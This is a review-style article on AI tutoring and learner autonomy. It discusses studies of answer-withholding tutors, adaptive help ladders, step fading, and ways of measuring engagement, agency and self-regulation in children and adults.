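Teachers can't usually see what students do when they leave a tutor that withholds answers. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) added a "See Solution" button to the tutor so they could see when students chose to get the answer. They studied 885 university students on an introductory programming course in Australasia.

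The students had three short tasks, one to write code and two to repair it. The assistant explained ideas but did not show code. After starting a conversation, a student could click a button to get a full answer, and the teachers had made clear that students were allowed to do this.

| Tasks on which students used the button | Students | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 73 |
| One | 160 | 72 |
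| Two | 158 | 73 |
| All three | 122 | 66 |

Half the students used the button to see a solution at least once. Those who used it once or twice did as well in the course's supervised exams as those who never did. The 14% who used it every time did worse. Weak students may have needed the solutions more, or looking at solutions so often may have held these students back. The study can't separate these explanations, because students chose when to click.

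Some clicked the button because they were stuck, and others wanted to check their work, save time or see whether the AI would get it right. A few blamed themselves, and one wrote, "Don't give us the option to be lazy." Many who didn't click wanted to solve the problem themselves, and some felt that using the button would be cheating.

The task itself may have encouraged clicking. The instructions for the first problem told students to start by asking the assistant to write the code, which it would refuse to do, and 39% then used the button, compared with 17% on the second problem. The guarded assistant also had no access to the task description, while the version behind the button did, so a student may have clicked because the first answer was too vague rather than to avoid thinking.

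Giving a tutor more information may not be enough to make students like it. Eastwood, Denny and Narne (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned 132 students in an introductory programming course to four assistants. The one that asked questions and had the full problem and the student's code got the worst ratings, and students felt it gave them less support in finishing the task. Perhaps students are more annoyed by getting only questions when the tutor clearly has the information it needs to answer.

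### Leaving the decision to the learner

CoMeT, a system built by Hou and colleagues, adjusts its help in stages. Its design rests on their distinction between doing the work and making the decisions. A tutor that only asks questions leaves both to the learner, while one that answers everything takes over both. CoMeT may do much of the work, but it first asks the learner to make the decisions on which that work depends.

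For each task, the designers list a few *decision points*, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. The tutor offers help with an open decision on a ladder:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
2. It asks again with a more specific hint.
3. It works through a smaller problem of the same kind and asks the learner to apply the idea.
4. If none of this has worked, it makes that one decision, explains why and carries on.

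CoMeT keeps track of the open decisions and the current rung separately. If $U_t$ is the set of open decisions at turn *t*, and $c_t$ is the set that the learner's latest message or work settles, then

$$U_{t+1} = U_t \setminus c_t$$

which simply removes the settled decisions from the list. The rung *r* follows its own rule:

$$r_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the learner took up the last help} \\ r_t + 1 & \text{if the tutor gave help and the learner did not take it up} \\ r_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

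This is the contingency rule with a complete reset, since any success returns the learner to the lightest help. She can also take up help without settling the decision, for instance by making real progress on it. Asking a factual question that the tutor can simply answer does not move her to heavier help. But she can't return to the lightest help by switching from asking for help to asking the tutor to do the work, because the tutor counts both kinds of request together.

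Suppose Mila, the nine-year-old who was learning fractions, uses a tutor like this for a word problem. Twenty-three children and two teachers are going to a museum in minibuses that seat eight passengers and cost 40 euros each. How much will the minibuses cost? The problem has two decision points: who needs a seat, and what to do about anyone left over.

Mila first asks for the answer. The tutor asks who needs a seat and points her to the start of the problem. She writes that 23 divided by 8 is 2 remainder 7. That leaves out the teachers, so *r* rises to 2, and the tutor asks again, hinting that the children aren't travelling alone. In her third message, Mila writes that there are 25 people. This settles the first decision, so only one remains in *U*, and *r* goes back to 1. The tutor then asks what should happen if the passengers don't fill the minibuses exactly.

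When Mila asks what 25 divided by 8 is, the tutor tells her it is 3 remainder 1. Giving her this answer doesn't count as a step up the ladder. In her fifth message, she says they need four minibuses because nobody can stay behind. By then she has made both decisions herself, so the tutor does a second calculation, 4 times 40, and writes out the solution.

If she had chosen three minibuses, the tutor might have asked how many seats three minibuses have. If that hadn't helped, it could have shown her that nine eggs need three boxes when each box holds four, and asked her to apply the same idea. It would have chosen four minibuses itself only after trying both hints.

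### Three tutors and 131 adults

Hou and colleagues compared this contingent tutor with an open assistant, which did whatever learners asked, and a question-only tutor, which went beyond questions only when a learner gave up or had been stuck for a long time. The analysis covered 131 adults, mostly aged 18 to 26, who used a different tutor for each of three Python programming tasks. The order of the tutors varied between people.

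| | Open assistant | Question-only tutor | Contingent tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on the approach, out of 5 | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to do the work | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put a plan or code in the workspace | 24% | 9% | 48% |
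| Complete programs written in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Sessions in which the tutor "surrendered" the full answer | 60% | 16% | 6% |

Learners put as much effort into working out an approach with the contingent tutor as with the question-only tutor, and more than with the open assistant. They were less frustrated with the contingent tutor than with the question-only tutor, but when they had to name the most frustrating of the three, as many chose the contingent tutor as the question-only tutor. They also kept asking the contingent tutor to do the work, about twice as often as they asked the question-only tutor.

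The last row of the table measures two different things. For the open assistant, it counts sessions in which the assistant wrote a complete program. For the other two tutors, it counts sessions in which the emergency rule for learners who gave up or stayed stuck applied. Only those two are comparable on this row, and the rule applied less than half as often with the contingent tutor as with the question-only tutor. The contingent tutor still gave away about as many answers as the open assistant, measured by the complete programs each wrote in the chat.

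Effort and demand are also different from learning. The researchers left out people who didn't finish, so everyone in the analysis had passed all three tasks. The experiment took one sitting and had no unassisted test afterwards, so nobody knows whether people who used the contingent tutor could program any better without it. Hou and colleagues propose a course-long study with a delayed test.

### When was it safe to reduce the help?

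CoMeT has access only to what learners type and the work they produce, whereas a human tutor sitting next to a child can watch her place a block or count a coin. Learners often didn't answer CoMeT's questions. After the first question on a decision, the next message resolved the difficulty only 37% of the time. Many learners fixed their plan or program without replying.

CoMeT determines whether a learner has resolved a difficulty by first checking for certain patterns in what the learner writes. If those are inconclusive, a language model judges, and in unclear cases a long enough message counts as success. The researchers examined 515 occasions when the tutor returned to its lightest help. They counted how often it later had to make one of the open decisions itself, which they took as a sign that it had reduced its help too soon.

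| What the learner had just done | Open decisions | Share the tutor later had to make |
|---|---|---|
| Explained a decision | 669 | 30% |
| Pasted in a plan or program | 332 | 26% |
| Said that everything was fine | 49 | 20% |
| Asked the tutor to do the work | 86 | 34% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 20 | 65% |

Overall, the tutor later had to make 29% of open decisions when the learner had addressed the decision the tutor asked about, and 40% when the learner had not. A long explanation was no better a sign than a short reply that the learner would manage without this help. A better version of CoMeT would therefore check the subject of a message before its length.

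But "safe" here means only that the tutor didn't have to step in later, not that the learner understood. The lowest figure in the table is also based on just 49 decisions, and the highest on just 20. This evidence is too weak to show that a tutor can rely on a learner who says she is fine.

### From adult programmers to nine-year-olds

It would be especially rash with children, who often misjudge what they know. A nine-year-old may type "ok" because she understands, because she wants the questions to stop, or because typing a proper answer is hard work. The adults in the experiment had volunteered, and most already used AI regularly in their coursework, so their level of frustration is a poor guide to how long a child would put up with being asked.

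The split between work and decisions is also less clear for children than for programmers. A programmer who has decided how fares should work may lose little if the tutor types the code, but Mila is still learning to divide. The tutor can reasonably tell her what 25 divided by 8 is if the lesson is about when to round up, but if the lesson is about division, it has done the part she needed to practise. Whoever writes the decision points therefore has to know which skill the lesson is meant to teach.

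Someone also has to write the decision points. Hou and colleagues prepared the decisions, common errors and matching patterns by hand for three tasks, whereas the company behind Kidlearn's successors has more than 40,000 exercises. A language model could draft the decision points, but with a badly chosen one, the tutor would ask about a trivial detail and do the important thinking itself.

### Fading in classrooms

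Older programs could already both increase and reduce help. Ecolab, which taught primary-school children about food chains, had five levels of help. Other programs remove steps from a worked example as the pupil improves and put them back if her results get worse. A right answer in these programs is a clearer sign of how the pupil is doing than a remark in a chat.

Two school studies cited by Hou and colleagues give some reasons for caution. In a 2015 study of teachers by Janneke van de Pol and others, highly contingent support improved achievement only when help was infrequent. In a 2026 study of an AI writing assistant in school English lessons, the assistant's step-by-step support made pupils more accurate during the lesson, but the weaker ones came to depend on it. Fading is meant to prevent such dependence, which a test taken with the support still in place would not reveal.

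Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues (2026) tried to support school pupils' self-regulation directly in a randomised trial (*Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*, *Educational Psychology Review*). The AI gave each pupil immediate feedback on thinking, motivation and monitoring.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes online mentoring for disadvantaged students, with an AI that could not give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. It concludes that AI used in this way can support self-regulation instead of replacing it. Because students received the mentoring, the rules and the AI together, the benefits may not be due to the AI alone.

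A trial with Taiwanese college students learning English did include programmed fading of the AI's help. *Agentic AI as a dual-role lecturer and teaching assistant* reports gains in learner autonomy, self-regulated learning and motivation. But the groups also had different kinds of tasks, and the paper leaves open whether the gains last once the AI is gone. A later test would only partly answer that. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* points out that a good score after the support has ended doesn't show that learners have made its strategies their own. A pupil may write a better essay because she remembers some useful phrases, yet never check her draft unless something prompts her. Researchers would have to look at how she works as well as what she produces.

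### All the steps, some of them, or none

A study of algebra students in the US state of Georgia shows that much depends on how a program fades its help. In *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?*, Reddig, Gupta and colleagues randomly assigned 110 technical college students to three versions of a practice program in the 2024–25 school year. Students at such colleges are 25 on average and often have jobs and families. Using the program was optional, and 276 other students in the same classes never used it.

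The first version showed every step of a problem, and students had to complete them all. The second showed only a box for the final answer, with a button that added the next step. The third was adaptive and hid more steps as the program's estimate of mastery rose:

$$\text{share of steps shown} = 1 - \text{estimated mastery}$$

A student with an estimated mastery of 25% saw the first 75% of the steps. She could also add more with the button.

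| | All steps | Steps on request | Adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average course grade | 65% | 79% | 76% |
| Grade difference from "all steps", after adjustment | – | 9.8 points (p = 0.018) | 7.6 points (p = 0.062) |
| Extra problems completed | – | 239 | 68 (not significant) |
| Chance of finishing a problem once started | 35% | about 65% | about 50% |

Students who could ask for steps did better than those who had to complete them all. But their grades were very close to those of the adaptive group, for whom the program chose the steps, so the study doesn't show that students did better by choosing for themselves.

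The on-request group may have done better because it practised more. Reddig and colleagues estimate that the extra problems account for about 28% of its advantage in grades, although the plausible range is from none to all of it. They also found that errors fell faster in the two groups with fewer steps. That comparison is less convincing because any mistake made the whole problem count as wrong, and a student filling in fifteen boxes has more chances to make a mistake than a student filling in one.

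Unlike the chess button, the request button gave students little reason to click just to get a problem over with. It showed the next step but left the student to do it, and once she had added a step she had to complete it, so asking for help made the problem longer.

The adaptive version had two weaknesses. New students saw every step at first, and earlier students of the program had found such long lists overwhelming. The adaptive version also always hid the last steps first, regardless of which steps the student knew. Suppose a problem has twelve steps, and a student has mastered the first nine but not the last three. With an estimated mastery of 75%, she would see steps one to three, which she can already do, and have to ask for the last three, which she needs.

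Reddig and colleagues suggest basing the display on each skill separately, or starting with few steps and adding more. The second idea, which is close to CoMeT's approach, may suit adults reviewing algebra they once learned, since they can often manage without the steps. A twelve-year-old who has never factored an expression may need to see all the steps first, and in a classroom she can't choose to stop using the program.

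## How engagement and autonomy are measured

The technical college students who could ask for steps completed far more problems than those who had to fill in every step. This difference in behavioural engagement doesn't show whether they thought harder, felt freer or became better at judging when they needed a step, because each of those requires a different measure. With young children, researchers also have to check that the child understands the question.

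### Minutes, problems and messages

The easiest measures come from a program's own records. They work at any age because children don't have to answer questions, though the same number can mean different things for a six-year-old and a twelve-year-old.

Minutes record how long a child had the program open or in use. Robinson and colleagues used this measure in their trials of an AI reading tutor. A session may be long because the child is absorbed or confused, or because the internet connection is slow. With six-year-olds, minutes may mainly show whether an adult started the session.

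Jansen and colleagues counted the problems children attempted in Math Garden. This count rises when problems get easier, when a child starts guessing, or when a mastery rule stops her from moving on. Twenty easy sums may take less thought than five hard ones, so researchers need to report difficulty and accuracy as well.

Message counts, as used in the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, measure how often a child writes to a tutor. But a one-word reply counts as much as a question the child thought of herself. Young children also type slowly, so a seven-year-old's message count partly reflects typing speed.

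### Would you like another puzzle?

Voluntary continuation means that a child carries on with an activity when free to stop. In *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, Sierksma and Brummelman (2025) asked Dutch children aged seven to nine, after an experiment on unrequested help, whether they wanted to do another puzzle. The measure also suits younger children because they make a decision instead of giving a rating.

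*A Growth Mindset Scale for Young Children (GM-C)* describes a finer version of this measure. After four problems that have no right answer, the researcher asks whether the child wants to keep playing or do something else. A child who wants to keep playing then chooses between "a few more" and "a whole bunch more". The score is 0 for doing something else, 0.5 for "a few more" and 1 for "a whole bunch more".

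Even preschoolers can usually follow tasks of this kind. In *Grit increases strongly in early childhood and is related to parental background*, 429 Austrian children aged three to six did three tasks, one of which measured perseverance. About 91% of them correctly answered all the questions that checked their understanding.

Whether a child chooses to continue depends heavily on the alternative, though. A boy may ask for more puzzles because he would otherwise have to go back to a spelling lesson, or because he wants to please the researcher. In an app with streaks, he may carry on to protect his streak. The measure is most convincing when the child has something equally pleasant to do instead and loses nothing by stopping.

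### Smileys, sliders and stars

Researchers usually measure emotional engagement by asking children to rate their enjoyment. Kidlearn used a slider with seven- and eight-year-olds, and Decimal Point used stars with 10- to 12-year-olds. Ratings can reflect the novelty of a program or relief at missing an ordinary lesson. If most children choose the top rating, as they did in Decimal Point, the scale has little room to show improvement.

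The best evidence on what children can answer comes from health research. *Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children* (Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 81 studies. It concluded that children under five can't report on their own health reliably, that children up to seven need a choice of just two answers, and that children over eight can use a three-point scale. Faces worked better than sliders or scales with worded options.

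*Literature review to characterize the empirical basis for response scale selection* reports general agreement that five-point scales suit children from the age of seven or eight. The other review is stricter, so the two disagree about the age group that used Kidlearn. Kidlearn's slider had 101 positions, far more than either review would support for a seven-year-old if children have to tell them apart. An average over many children can still be informative, but one child's move from 20 to 30 probably means little.

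The faces drawn on a rating scale can also affect children's answers. In several studies that Coombes and colleagues reviewed, children reported more pain when the "no pain" end of the scale had a smiling face than when it had a neutral one. They seem to have been reporting their mood as well as their pain. A child who is proud of a high score might likewise choose a happy face for a game she found dull.

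Sierksma and Brummelman let children practise on a six-face scale by rating ice cream. Researchers could also have children rate something most of them dislike, such as a visit to the dentist. A child who gives both the happiest face may not have understood the scale.

### Options, and whether children use them

A researcher can count the options in a program without asking the child anything. In their first Decimal Point experiment, Nguyen and colleagues let one group choose the order of the games and when to stop. But counting options can overstate a child's control if the options all lead to the same exercise, or if the child doesn't know they exist, as when a six-year-old can't read the menu.

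The Decimal Point researchers also measured departures from the default path, which show whether children use their options. But departures don't show whether a child chose deliberately, because a child may follow the path after considering it and agreeing with it, or leave it by clicking at random.

Researchers could learn more by randomly varying which option the program selects by default. Suppose 80% of children choose number lines when the program has already selected them, and 30% do when it has selected pizzas. The default would then have changed the choice of about half the children. This shows how much of the apparent choice came from the designer, though not which children made a real decision.

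In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) argue that researchers too often treat engagement as a sign of agency. They found ten studies related to learner agency in earlier proceedings of Learning at Scale, the educational technology conference where they presented the paper. None of the studies measured agency separately from engagement, help seeking or similar behaviour.

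One of the ten studies compared versions of a Python programming course. More choice, together with more information about the options, was associated with greater engagement and motivation but not with better learning. The researchers attributed the lack of improvement in learning to the extra burden of making decisions.

Borchers and colleagues are particularly concerned about automation, because a program that plans the work, sets the pace and offers help unasked can keep a learner busy while she makes fewer decisions herself. They add that low activity can sometimes be a sensible strategy. They consider it still an open question whether automation weakens people's ability to direct their own learning.

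They define agency as authority over a particular decision, including who can start, refuse or override an action. They ask researchers to specify five things, preferably in advance:

1. The decision, such as what a pupil does when she gets stuck.
2. The people and systems that take part in it, and the power each one has.
3. The way the program presents the options, including any default.
4. The evidence, what it leaves unobserved, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.
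5. The period over which to judge the consequences.

Suppose two programs offer the same hint, one through a button and the other automatically after two mistakes. Both may record that a pupil read the hint, but she chose to get help only if she pressed the button. When the hint appeared automatically, she at most decided not to refuse it. The records also don't show whether she felt able to refuse, and Borchers and colleagues point out that perceived control and recorded behaviour need not match.

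The framework is useful because it replaces vague claims, such as "supports agency", with ones that can be tested, such as "lets pupils refuse a hint". But it is a proposal with no new data on learners, and Borchers and colleagues have yet to test whether two researchers using it would describe the same program in the same way. It also deals mainly with learner control, so researchers still need separate measures of perceived autonomy and self-regulation.

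### Asking children whether the choice felt like theirs

Researchers usually measure perceived autonomy and motivation with questionnaires. Kidlearn's questionnaire added up very different reasons for playing, so its total is hard to interpret. Also, a child who likes a game may agree with every positive statement about it.

The health reviews offer limited guidance here. Pain is easier to report than the feeling of acting by one's own will, so a scale that works for pain may fail for autonomy. Coombes and colleagues also include a study of children aged 8 to 16 in which negative wording consistently changed the answers. A young child can easily take a negative statement such as "I did not feel forced to play" to mean its opposite.

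Concrete questions are probably safer. A researcher could ask a seven-year-old, "Who picked this game, you or the tablet?" instead of asking whether she experienced choice. The program's records would show whether she was right. This check is worthwhile because, in Sierksma and Brummelman's experiments, children given a direct answer were more likely than those given a hint to misreport the help they had received. A second question, "Did you want to play it?", comes closer to measuring perceived autonomy, because a child can be glad that someone else picked.

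### Self-regulation scales

Self-regulation questionnaires ask learners whether they plan, check their work and keep going when it is hard. Dai and colleagues used one with 15- and 16-year-olds in their first physics experiment. The answers describe what learners believe about their habits, so a pupil who starts to notice her mistakes may rate herself lower than before even though her self-regulation has improved.

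Younger children may be unable to answer at all. In *Importance of Maternal Persistence in Young Children's Persistence*, mothers rated three- to six-year-olds because the researchers thought the children couldn't judge their own persistence. The researchers acknowledge that parents may be biased. Parents also see little of what a child does at school. Comparing a child's predictions with her results, as Mila's program did, tests one part of self-regulation without asking her to describe it.

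The largest summary of this research is hard to interpret because questionnaires are a weak measure. Achuthan's meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence and learner autonomy* (December 2025) combined 92 results from 32 studies with 3,029 participants. Despite its title, it covers self-regulation, self-directed learning and achievement, not learner control or perceived autonomy. Self-directed learning here means setting goals and continuing to study beyond what a teacher requires.

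| Outcome | Studies | Average effect, in standard deviations | Plausible range for the average | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall self-regulation | 11 | 1.61 | 0.14 to 3.09 | 99% |
| Planning, monitoring and evaluating | 10 | 0.38 | 0.22 to 0.53 | 31% |
| Motivation and emotions | 6 | 0.51 | 0.16 to 0.85 | 56% |
| Time, effort and help seeking | 6 | 0.91 | −1.05 to 2.87 | 98% |
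| Self-directed learning | 8 | 1.11 | 0.05 to 2.18 | 91% |
| Learning outcomes | 7 | 0.35 | 0.04 to 0.66 | 69% |

The studies differ so much that their average effect, 1.61, is a poor guide to any particular program. Taken literally, it would put the average student with AI ahead of about 95% of those without it. Given the published variation, the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from about −4 to +7, a range that includes impossibly large harms and benefits. Leaving out a single study can reduce the average to 0.91. Two of the three tests for publication bias also suggested that studies with disappointing results may be missing.

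Achuthan attributes some of the variation to the mix of instruments. Most of this research uses questionnaires, which differ from one another, while some uses records of what students did. The smaller figure for planning, monitoring and evaluating is more believable than the overall score because the results behind it agree with each other much better. The meta-analysis didn't test whether the timing of the assessment mattered, so it can't show whether the gains lasted without AI.

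It also provides little evidence about children. Achuthan gives the participants' ages as 18 to 37, although the title of one cited study refers to school pupils. Effects on overall self-regulation were larger among older participants, but we can't extend a trend among adults to eight-year-olds.

### Reading motivation from a chat

Developers can also try to infer these qualities from conversations. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes measures that combine automatic analysis of chats with standard tests and short questionnaires. The measures track qualities including "autonomous motivation", "productive engagement" and "task persistence". The company and its university partners are testing them with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18.

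OpenAI's measure of "autonomous motivation" has a misleading name. OpenAI defines the term as how much learners shape their own studies instead of being directed by the model. In self-determination theory, a student who follows the model's plan because she sees the point of it has high autonomous motivation, but she might score low on OpenAI's measure. Persistence is also hard to infer from a chat, since a student who closes it and works the problem out on paper may look as if she has given up.

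Durham University's blog post *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* questions why a company needs to invent a new measure to show that its product works. The concern is reasonable, but according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the Estonian trial uses standardised tests as well as chats, and also tracks motivation, persistence and self-regulation. If the chat measures predict what students later do without AI, the objection will be much weaker.

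### Taking the help away

An unassisted test shows what a learner can do alone, as the exam did in the Turkish chatbot experiment. It can work even with very young children if the task needs no reading. Smit and colleagues used one with three-year-olds. But a poor score doesn't show whether the child lacked the skill or stopped trying, so some researchers also measure persistence.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 paid American participants, recruited through Prolific, an online research platform for adults. The paper doesn't give their ages. One group had an AI assistant, based on GPT-5, that already had each problem and its answer, while the other group worked alone. The researchers then took the assistant away and gave everyone the same three problems, which they could skip without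 penalty.

| Three final problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved after working alone | Skipped after using AI | Skipped after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: fractions, 305 people analysed | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment: fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment: reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in solving was significant in all three experiments, but the difference in skipping was not significant in the second (p = 0.24). The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and because the assistant could supply those answers, weak participants were more likely to stay in the AI group. The second experiment used a test before the practice to avoid this, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points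 to six.

Skipped problems count as wrong, so the results for scores and skipping overlap. In the first experiment, extra skips account for about nine points of the 17-point gap in scores, and extra wrong answers account for about eight. A study that reported only the scores would not show how much of the gap came from skipping.

Liu and colleagues go too far in treating skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability. Someone who can't remember how to divide fractions has more reason to skip, and people paid a fixed amount can finish sooner by skipping. The group without AI had also just practised alone, and one of the final fraction problems was identical to a practice problem, so some of the AI group's apparently lower persistence may be a lack of practice.

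In the second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the difference.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. The experiments are good evidence that briefly using an assistant that gives answers can lower adults' unassisted performance, and weaker evidence that it makes them give up. They don't show how long either effect lasts or whether children would react the same way. A version for ten-year-olds should give the children a reason to try, and should repeat the test on another day.

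### One tutor, three verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Two hundred ten-year-olds practise fractions with the same AI tutor for four weeks. Half, chosen at random, have to click an icon to open the tutor. For the others, the tutor often opens by itself after a mistake. Every child makes 30 mistakes.

| Average per child (invented numbers) | Child opens the tutor | Tutor opens itself |
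|---|---|---|
| Messages | 12 | 24 |
| Requests for help that the child started | 6 | 3 |
| Unassisted test, out of 20 | 12.0 | 10.5 |

A company that counts messages will report that engagement has doubled with the new version, while a researcher who counts the requests children start themselves will report that their initiative has halved. A teacher who looks only at the test will conclude that the new version teaches less, and may not care about the other two results.

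The extra messages were all replies to the tutor or follow-up questions, so they don't show that children wanted more help. The fall in requests is also misleading, because children had fewer chances to ask when the tutor opened first. Suppose it opened on its own after 20 of a child's 30 mistakes. The child then had ten chances to ask and used three, or 30%. Children with the icon had 30 chances and used six, or 20%, so they asked less often per chance.

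This still doesn't prove that they became better at seeking help, because the ten remaining mistakes may have been harder ones.

### The smallest useful set

A trial of this tutor could use four measures to detect a trade-off between engagement and autonomy. It would randomly assign children to the two versions and test them on fractions beforehand.

1. **A free choice to continue.** At the end of several sessions, children choose between more fractions and another pleasant activity, with no rewards at stake. Minutes and messages can't replace this, because the school sets the minutes and the tutor produces many of the messages.
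2. **A record of who decided.** For each mistake, the program records whether the child had a chance to ask, whether she asked, and whether she accepted or closed help that she hadn't requested. Without this record, the researchers wouldn't know whether the new version had changed her control in practice.
3. **Two spoken questions about that day's help.** "Who decided when you got help, mostly you or mostly the tablet?" shows whether she noticed the difference. "Was that how you wanted it?" shows whether she minded. Records can't answer the second question, and a child who enjoys the program may still feel pushed around by it.
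4. **A session a week later with the same plain program for everyone.** Children first solve new problems without help and predict whether each answer is right. Then the icon returns, and they can ask for help if they want it. The first part measures learning and how well they judge their own work, while the second shows whether they ask when they are stuck. Results from the earlier lessons can't show this because the tutor was making some of those decisions for them.

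The clearest sign of a trade-off would be that children using the new version chose to continue more often but felt less in control of the help they got, or later judged and managed their work less well. Their unassisted scores would show whether they had at least learned more about fractions. The researchers should decide before the trial how large a change in each measure would matter.

The researchers would also need more than 200 children. If 70% of one group and 60% of the other said they got help the way they wanted it, a trial would need about 350 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigned whole classes to each group instead of individual children. With a smaller trial, the researchers could easily find the rise in engagement and miss the loss of autonomy.
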